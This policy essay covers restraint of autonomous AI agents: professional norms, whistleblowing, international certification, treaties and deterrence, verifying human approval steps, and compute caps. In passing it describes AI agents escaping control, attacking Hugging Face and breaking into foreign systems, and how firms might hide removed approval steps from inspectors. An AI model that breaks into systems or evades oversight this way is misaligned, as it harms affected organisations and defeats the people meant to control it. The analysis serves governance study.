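Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that using it to make babies would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Several scientists abroad had heard of his plans but not alerted the public, so the profession's disapproval came too late to stop him. A Chinese court sentenced him in 2019 to three years in prison for practising medicine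 illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

Punishing a scientist for an illicit experiment on embryos may discourage others, and few couples need the technique because most of those at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead. Neither reason applies fully to AI. The first agent to escape human control might endanger everyone, while one illicit experiment on embryos endangers a few children. A company that gives up agents also has no substitute that does all the same work.

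Mirror life would consist of cells built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked. They asked researchers not to create such bacteria, and funders not to support the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They would still allow research on mirror molecules for use as drugs. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells themselves.

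The scientists who warned about mirror life spoke up at least a decade before anyone was likely to create it, when no company or customer depended on it. AI engineers are considering restraint after companies have begun selling agents, so their closest equivalent to mirror life is probably a kind of agent that no company has built yet, such as a very capable long-term planner.

### What AI employees have asked for

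Google employees won the best-known concession. In 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to cancel its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyse drone footage with AI, and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. However, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and Google dropped the pledge on weapons in February 2025.

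In a later dispute, employees tried to stop their companies from taking work that a competitor had refused. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 people at those two companies urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

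Professional codes are broader. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society for computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm, take extraordinary care with the risks of machine learning and report dangers, outside their organisation if necessary. But the heaviest penalty is expulsion, and an expelled member can still build AI agents, whereas a doctor who loses a licence has to stop practising. The code also sets no limit on autonomy, so an engineer could remove the approval step from invoice software without clearly breaking the code.

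In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), current and former employees of AI companies asked for freedom to speak about risks. They asked companies to create anonymous channels to boards and regulators, stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and not retaliate against staff who go public when other channels fail. California's SB 53 gave whistleblowers some legal protection the following year, though others had also campaigned for it.

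The largest of these cross-company efforts is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories at the launch on 28 July. A GitHub user's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

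The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately or promise to refuse any work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Signing was also fairly safe. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and the blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an OpenAI statement supporting the letter. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many people would refuse an assignment. Even so, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names from the public list, which suggests that some saw a risk in signing.

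John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge that developers may need to coordinate. This matters in Granovetter's model because people can respond only to colleagues whose views they can see. An engineer who thought ten colleagues were worried can now see that hundreds are.

It is hard to tell what else the letter changed. The White House accord and Amodei's plan for pacing followed in September, but so did the fallout from the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter.

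### Replacement, pay and disagreement

A company can replace an engineer who refuses. In the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, it only has to replace the engineer whose threshold is 0 before anyone else joins in. Then nobody would refuse first, and the other 99 would keep working. Some researchers may even move to companies with fewer limits. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, says a company that holds back can lose its best researchers to rivals.

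Engineers who refuse to work on a project are harder to replace when few people have their skills. If a company needs 20 of its 100 engineers for a project, it can continue until 81 refuse. But if only six people know how to run its largest training system, and it needs four of them, three refusals would stop the work until the company trained or recruited someone, which might take months. Specialists can therefore delay a project by themselves, but a lasting halt requires their potential replacements to refuse too.

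High pay makes refusal more expensive. In the earlier example, an engineer willing to lose $70,000 needed 30 colleagues to go first. If refusing alone cost $5 million instead of $100,000, and each colleague still reduced that cost by 1%, the same engineer would need 99. Such sums are realistic at the leading companies. In July, Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, described many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires.

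Wealth can also make people more independent. An engineer who is already rich might be willing to lose $2 million, which would lower the threshold from 99 to 60. Jacob Coxon, who signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported in September. He later pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. His resignation shows that money isn't decisive for everyone, though it doesn't show how many others would follow.

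A norm among engineers at the leading companies can't constrain people who build agents on models those companies have already released. Mitchell and colleagues give an example in which a loop of only two lines of code turns a model into a multi-step agent. The people who train models could still influence what customers have to work with by refusing to train a model for long-term planning, or to release one that outsiders could easily turn into a dangerous agent. Those refusals would limit how capable new agents become, but would not affect models already released.

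Practitioners also disagree about the danger. Some think powerful AI could kill everyone, while others consider this far-fetched and would never refuse work because of it. If 20 engineers out of 100 would never refuse, a project that needs only 20 can go ahead even if the other 80 refuse.

Researchers and engineers can support a norm without all holding the same fear, however. Mitchell and colleagues argue mostly from familiar harms, such as an agent that leaks private messages or drains a bank account. An engineer who dismisses talk of extinction can still agree that software shouldn't pay new suppliers without approval. *Pacing the Frontier* drew wide support with a request for the option to slow down. But a request mild enough for nearly everyone to accept may restrain very little.

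The most serious new problem is that AI now does part of the engineering, including writing most of the code at Anthropic, according to Axios. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, and better models reduce the number a project needs from 80 to 20. The company could then lose 80 engineers and continue the project, when previously it could lose only 20. Developers could train models to decline certain work, but the employer would decide what the models refuse, so the engineers would lose their independent check.

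For now, people set research priorities and decide which systems to release, and the few who do so have a great deal of influence. Engineers who want to use their scarcity as leverage therefore have a reason to act early.

### Whistleblowers and the route to law

A whistleblower can be effective without persuading any colleagues. If one engineer tells a regulator that the company has secretly removed an approval step, the regulator can act even if everyone else stays silent and the company soon replaces the engineer. In the earlier compliance example, an authority needed a 53% chance of punishing a breach but had only 51%. If whistleblowers raised its chance of discovering the breach from 80% to 90%, its chance of punishing it would rise to about 58%.

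Whistleblowing works only if there is a rule to enforce and the whistleblower is reasonably safe. An engineer who might lose millions of dollars in shares will want more than a promise of confidentiality. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin described signs, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, that protections for AI whistleblowers might win large majorities from both parties. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

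Practitioners can also use a norm to prepare for a law. When they agree on which designs they should not build, they give legislators a workable definition, and by following the norm they show that companies can afford to comply. Once the law passes, engineers sacrifice much less by refusing to build a prohibited agent, because they are only asking their employer to obey the law. The law also binds people who never accepted the norm.

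Berg's letter led to federal guidelines in just under two years. At that pace, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would have rules by mid-2028, when their employers may need far fewer staff.

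## Enforcement across borders

A law that requires an approval step binds even engineers who never accepted the norm, but usually only in the country that passed the law. Leakage is the movement of restricted activity to places or actors that a rule doesn't cover.

### Three ways around a national rule

If the United States required a clerk to approve every payment that software makes, a vendor could move to a country without the rule and sell its unrestricted agent from there. An American company could subscribe to a foreign agent over the internet, without anything passing through customs. It could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers it learned in training, and run it on its own computers. A developer can't recall a model after publishing it, and a short program is enough to turn many models into agents.

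American export controls on AI chips already have gaps. Chinese companies could use advanced American chips without importing them, by renting them in data centres in third countries. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on 16 November 2026 to stop this.

A government can limit some leakage by regulating customers as well as vendors. For example, a rule that American companies may not pay suppliers without a person's approval would apply no matter who wrote the software or where it runs, and bank records would show many of the breaches.

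The customers' foreign competitors would still escape the rule, but often that matters little. If fully automated invoice handling costs a furniture maker 0.2% of its revenue, and requiring approval doubles that cost, the rule adds 20 cents to the cost of a $100 chair, and few buyers would switch to a foreign chair over that. A drug company, however, could lose far more to a foreign rival if its research agents had to wait for approval.

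### How far behind the alternatives are

Leakage through foreign and open-weight models does less damage if those models are much worse. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

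Their estimate is a year old and compares countries rather than open and closed models. It is still a rough guide to the open-weight lag, because DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish their weights. The lag would be longer if those developers kept their best models private, and shorter if an American company released the weights of a model close to the frontier.

The lag limits how large a performance penalty a national rule can impose before customers have a better unrestricted alternative. If the best models improve by 5% a month, a model six months behind performs about 75% as well as the leader. A bounded version of the leading model would still outperform that model if its penalty were below about 25%. With a lag of three months, the limit falls to about 14%.

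On the GitHub figures, developers without unsupervised agents lose about 12% of their commits, which is within both limits. Developers without any agents lose about 51%, and the lag would have to be almost 15 months to offset that. This comparison assumes equal prices, but an open-weight model may be cheaper to run.

If American developers paused improvements to their models, they would lose their six-month lead in six months. A limit on design need not have this effect, because they could keep their lead by improving bounded models at the usual rate.

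### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments use access to their markets to spread AI rules. An International AI Organization would audit whether each country has adopted minimum standards and can enforce them. It would certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

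The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

The threat works only if the certified countries buy enough. Suppose a country without the rules could sell a fraction *a* more AI products in every market still open to it, because its agents are unrestricted, but would lose access to a share *m* of the world market. It earns more by seeking certification when

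(1 + *a*)(1 − *m*) < 1, or *m* > *a*/(1 + *a*).

Certified countries need to make up only about 17% of the market if unrestricted agents sell 20% better, but more than 50% if the agents sell twice as well. A country with a large home market, such as China, has less to lose than these figures imply, because its companies can always sell at home.

The 50% case also shows how the arrangement could collapse. If certified countries held 55% of the market and a country with 10% left the arrangement, the others would hold 45%, and each exporter among them could then earn more by leaving too. Trager and colleagues want to make the import and export bans a condition of certification, so that a country can't stay certified while it trades freely with outsiders. Governments then wouldn't have to agree on a punishment each time. But Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state might set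 off a cascade of others.

National regulators would inspect the companies, and the international organisation would check the regulators. Trager and colleagues prefer this arrangement because countries with leading laboratories fear that foreign inspectors would steal their secrets. But it relies on regulators who may want their own country's companies to win. The organisation could also inspect companies directly for countries that lack the expertise.

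An import ban is harder to apply to AI than to airlines because a chair looks the same whether a clerk or an unrestricted agent paid for the wood. Certifiers of sustainable timber solve a similar problem by auditing every company that handles the wood, but auditing all the software behind all goods would be a vast undertaking. Banning only products sold as AI services would be more practical, but the furniture maker would keep its 20-cent advantage. Neither ban would stop someone from downloading a model, although the standards could require developers to get approval before publishing one.

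Trager and colleagues suggest that countries license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They don't propose a limit on autonomy, though governments could add one to the minimum standards if they agreed on it. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say a few major countries could begin. They don't say how large a performance penalty those countries should accept.

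### A treaty that counts chips

Scher and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence anywhere. Their draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The 10²⁴ limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap and about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a model released in January 2025.

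Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using sales records, power consumption, informants and inspections. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Running continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, 16 chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit and just over a week to reach the lower one. A small group could therefore do some training that needs approval without any inspector seeing it.

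The coalition would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and people could eventually train dangerous models on home computers. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough that governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. The agreement could still fail if someone developed another kind of AI that needs little computation.

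Countries that refused to join would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If a government or company worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose economic sanctions and visa bans, and eventually disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues consider American and Chinese membership essential. They expect the two countries to be able to bring in nearly all others, and warn that an agreement between only the two would probably fail within a couple of years, when the next country caught up.

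Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, industry and investors would lose money, and inspectors might learn secrets. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to monitor computing and researchers, but think a company or state that controlled a superintelligence would be more dangerous. In their view, even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies accepting these losses and risks. They judged that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree.

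Like Aguirre's caps, the treaty would do little for the clerk in the accounts department, because people could keep running existing models as agents. It would protect bounded designs only from much more capable agents that nobody has built yet. It would also prohibit training a large Scientist AI from scratch, unless the members made an exception.

### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states may restrain each other without a formal agreement. If one country seems close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, they can threaten to sabotage the project, for instance with a cyberattack. This threat gives each country a reason not to start such a project. The paper calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang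 say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and how to keep it stable, not calling for attacks.

The states monitor each other through espionage, and none has to join an agreement. But each must be able to damage the other's projects and must accept that its own remain open to attack. A country that protected its data centres perfectly would no longer be restrained by the threat of attack.

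*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also favours cooperation over a race, regards deterrence as promising but doubts that it could stop progress permanently. If sabotage destroyed three months' work every year, a three-year project would still finish after four years. Deterrence also risks escalation. If developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, and misjudging a rival's data centre could start a war.

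Deterrence is also too blunt to enforce ordinary limits on AI autonomy. No government would attack a foreign data centre because its customers let AI systems pay invoices without human approval. Deterrence could at most discourage a few frontier projects, and only if a rival government could tell which ones were dangerous.

| | Certification | Treaty | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | National regulators, audited by an international body | Coalition inspectors and intelligence agencies | Rival states' spies |
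| Sanction | Lost trade in AI products and chips | Economic sanctions, then disruption of the project | Sabotage, possibly leading to war |
| Who must take part | Countries with a large enough share of the market | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | Rivals able to attack each other's projects |
| Loss to accept | Cost of the standards and of trade with outsiders | More capable general AI, the American lead and some secrecy | Slower frontier projects and a lasting risk of attack |

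Of certification, a treaty and deterrence, only certification could enforce a detailed design rule, because national regulators would apply it inside their own countries. It also requires the least from governments that distrust one another. A treaty or deterrence would make more sense for a system so dangerous that even one, anywhere in the world, would be unacceptable.

### Counting chips and checking designs

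An approval step is harder to inspect than chips, because it is a few lines of software, while chips are physical objects that a few companies make and an inspector can count. The same chips can answer a clerk's question about a supplier or send an agent its next instruction, and the calculations may be identical. The difference is whether a person or another program receives the answer, and the recipient may be in another building or country.

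Scher and colleagues would first have inspectors check whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. They say even this would probably require continuing physical access at first. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and an owner whose chips nobody has located could refuse to install the necessary software. They want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant controls on the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections. None of these measures alone would show whether a clerk had read an invoice.

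A design can also change after the inspector leaves. Suppose a company removes its approval step on one day in ten. Twelve surprise one-day visits a year would have a 72% chance of catching this at least once if the company couldn't restore the step when the inspector arrived, but restoring it in software takes seconds. An inspector therefore needs a record of the agent's actions that the company can't alter, and needs to know that the record covers every agent. Foreign inspectors would need access to some of the company's most sensitive data to check this.

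The tools for international verification do not seem ready. In 2023 Trager and colleagues assumed that regulators could check that a developer had trained a model on the hardware it had declared. Two years later Scher and colleagues thought inspectors would still have to be on site with the chips. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 still called for work on tools to pace AI research.

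Governments could begin with an agreement on what they can already verify, such as the number and location of chips, while each country enforces rules on approval steps at home. Countries would then have to trust each other's word about the designs in use, which may be acceptable for agents that process invoices but not for agents that do AI research.

### Military and intelligence systems

The most autonomous systems may be outside all of these rules. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The EU's AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exceptions across the countries it covers. Governments may have separate military rules, but they often don't publish them, so outsiders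 can't tell whether they exist.

Trager and colleagues excluded military AI for practical reasons. Arms control is slow and often fails, and they didn't want it to delay civilian rules. Most investment in AI was also private. In 2022, the US government invested about $3 billion and American companies invested $47 billion. They expect civilian rules to affect military systems indirectly, since armed forces buy much of the same technology. They also expect these rules to let regulators practise inspection methods that might later work for weapons.

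A military exception could also weaken the civilian rule. A laboratory that built unrestricted agents for an army would keep the staff and training methods that the rule was meant to make unprofitable, and could adapt the agents for civilian customers if the rule ever lapsed. The exception's scope depends on its wording. The EU's version includes the word "exclusively", so a company can't escape the Act by selling the same agent to both an army and civilian customers.

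Military demand for AI is growing. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, in *Bessent*). Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in AI-assisted warfare, but neither had passed by late November.

An army also has less reason than a company to accept a bounded design, because it can't check during a battle whether the enemy's drones are also waiting for an operator. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He fears that commanders under pressure will rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone specifies which decisions people must make.

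### The United States and China since September 2026

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. China's foreign ministry said the next round would be in November, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Before the US and China could use their planned AI incident channel, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent from one country breaking into computers in the other.

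*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such exchanges could make a later agreement easier to verify. But testing what a model can do before release doesn't show whether customers will keep a person in charge when they use it.

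Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" and that people should always be involved in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that Bessent didn't expect the agreement to affect the competition for AI supremacy.

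This comes closer to a limit on autonomy than anything else the two governments have announced, and it concerns the systems that civilian rules leave out. However, VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Bessent did not define a major action, and a general who approves a plan once and lets software choose a thousand targets is arguably "involved". He also did not mention inspectors or a penalty.

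No account of a formal dialogue round in November appears to be public. Frudd reports that Trump said the two leaders had agreed to "joint guardrails" and that he was open to reasonable regulation if it didn't destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. These positions rule out most versions of an international inspectorate for now and suggest he would tolerate only a small performance penalty.

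Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit.

Neither government has agreed to restrict what its developers build, but the incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a prompt call from Washington would give Beijing a reason to wait before retaliating. Triolo thinks such a channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. A prompt call would also require the company to notice quickly that its agent had escaped. In July, OpenAI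 took several days to find out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

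## How long the arrangement must last

Scher and colleagues think their treaty might have to last for decades, while Amodei has asked for "an extra year or two". They differ partly because they want the time for different things.

### Three reasons to wait

Some people want a short delay to prepare for stronger agents. A year or two might be enough to repair vulnerable computer systems and train inspectors. Others want restraint until someone can show that the agents are safe, however long that takes. A lasting choice not to build certain systems goes further, because it would apply even to safe ones. People might make that choice if they did not want machines to replace them.

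| Aim | What institutions have to do | What ends the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Short delay | Bind the leading companies quickly and make sure someone uses the time to prepare | A date |
| Restraint until agents are safe | Keep the rule effective as technology changes, and judge evidence of safety | A test |
| Lasting choice | Keep public consent and detect violations indefinitely | A change in what people want |

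A two-year delay might pass without a change of government, but a rule lasting 28 years would have to survive seven American presidential elections. If it had a 90% chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 48% chance of surviving all seven.

Evidence for one of these aims rarely supports another. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August suggests that a company can tolerate a short delay, but not that it would give up the same work for ten years. Proof that an agent always obeys its owner might remove the safety reason for restraint, but it wouldn't address Aguirre's worry that obedient superhuman systems could fight on their owners' behalf.

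Fear of an early disaster is a reason for delay, but it doesn't determine how long the delay should last. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's board, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine calls this view an outlier and notes that even most people who fear such extreme risks think they are more likely a few years away. According to Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. That condition has no set date and could take far longer than six months to meet.

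Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They would prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, and governments could shorten the halt if the problem turned out to be easy.

### How a fixed compute cap erodes

A compute cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same capability from less computation. Suppose training a model takes ten times the computation the cap allows. If training becomes *g* times more efficient each year, the model will fit under the cap after log 10/log *g* years.

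Estimates of *g* vary widely. Scher and colleagues use three, based on a historical trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models with later ones that matched them using less computation. The gains range from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but the researchers have little data and consider the method quite unreliable. The table also includes rates of six and 16 to show results for values between the estimates.

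| Efficiency gain per year | Time until the model fits under the cap |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 10 times | 1 year |
| 16 times | 10 months |
| 400 times | Under 5 months |

These times assume steady progress, but much of the past gain came from a few inventions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If an invention with the same effect arrived just after the cap began, the 2.1 years would shrink to less than four months.

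Progress also seems to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that very small runs, of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, may have gained only 20-fold over a decade in which an earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain. At that slower rate, the model would take nearly eight years to fit. But the caps proposed by Aguirre and by Scher and colleagues are at least 100 million times higher than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so developers could still use most of the known improvements.

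A cap might instead prevent developers from finding methods that work only at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks this could slow algorithmic progress a great deal, but the testing organisation METR did not foresee any bottleneck, which he counts as evidence against the idea.

AI's help with research could have the opposite effect. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and found that the company's capability index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year and its pace also doubled, efficiency would rise ninefold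 a year, and the model would fit under the cap in just over a year.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding properly.

Better algorithms also increase the number of companies a regulator has to watch. Pilz, Heim and Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that more developers can afford a given level of performance as its cost falls. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the biggest investors normally keep their lead because they use the same savings to advance the frontier. Under a cap on computation, they couldn't add more to stay ahead, so more rivals would probably catch up with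 them at the limit.

### Longer tasks under a fixed ceiling

A fixed ceiling on autonomy has the opposite problem, because it becomes more expensive to obey as agents improve. Suppose the law requires a person to review an agent's work after every stretch of work that would take a person 16 hours. If the best agents can only complete 16-hour tasks, the rule costs little. If the longest task they can complete doubles in length every four months, it reaches 128 hours after one year and 1,024 after two. An agent doing a 1,024-hour task would have to stop for review 63 times before finishing.

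The temptation to break the rule could grow even if its wording and penalties stayed the same. Suppose autonomy adds $1 billion to a company's profit this year and the amount doubles annually. In the earlier compliance example, the authority had a 51% chance of imposing a $7.5 billion sanction, an expected cost of about $3.8 billion. After just under two years, the added profit would exceed that cost, and breaking the rule would become profitable.

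The figures for task length come from METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Over two years, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 210 hours at the slower rate and about 4,700 at the faster one.

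METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to about 4,000 hours, or two working years, within two years.

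Most of the human times in the new set are estimates. This was already a problem in January, when METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the earlier data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that different assumptions changed doubling times by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is four months, an error of that size moves the date at which a ceiling starts to hurt by only about five months.

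Another reason for caution about the past trend is that some of the early growth was easier to achieve than it looked. In a statistical study, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Why profit may not keep up

A vendor of invoice software gains almost nothing when agents become able to do 1,000-hour tasks, because an invoice takes ten minutes. The gain from autonomy grows fastest where customers have long projects to hand over, and even there it may grow more slowly than the measured length of tasks agents can complete.

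METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and software can score the results. Real work often depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a long job may be of little use if the customer needs weeks to discover that it has failed.

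Results from actual work are much weaker. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible assignments. Extrapolating from METR's chart at the same success rate gives task lengths 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

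AI models are particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations for its research, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

However, agents are still improving quickly at real work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher there used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% from September.

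OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's people or 30% of its computing power. The survey measured stated preferences, not productivity, but a rule that took those agents away would meet strong resistance at a laboratory. An approval step could therefore last for decades in accounting but fail within a few years in AI research.

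### What could strengthen a rule as it ages

A vendor that has paid to comply with a rule might defend it, even after opposing it at first. If the vendor has spent $20 million on approval screens, logs and audits, repeal would not return that money and would let new competitors avoid the same expense.

Other companies, including auditors, insurers and makers of guardrails, could come to depend on the rule for their income. Similarly, DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, supported international limits on them before governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and later sold substitutes. Bounded AI may get less help of this kind, because a bounded design may never do everything an unrestricted agent can, whereas the substitutes did much the same job as the old chemicals.

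Public support can deter politicians from repealing a safety law. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. The signatories chose to take part, so their number doesn't measure general opinion. The statement also doesn't support a permanent ban, since it allows development once both conditions are met.

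Accidents can quickly create support for a rule. Break-ins by AI agents did this for Amodei's plan, although The Indian Express notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with it. But if a rule prevents further accidents, people may forget why they wanted it. Regulators could slow this by publishing near misses, provided companies report them.

### The case against a long wait

The benefits people forgo add up every year. Suppose one more year of waiting lowers the chance of a permanent disaster by one percentage point. The wait is worthwhile if people consider the disaster worse than losing 100 years of those benefits. If the following year lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, they would have to consider it worse than losing 1,000 years of them. Restraint until agents are safe is therefore hard to justify for long unless safety research keeps making progress.

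Scher and colleagues would reduce the loss by letting people develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. As with Aguirre's caps, people would still lose any benefits that only a more capable general system could provide.

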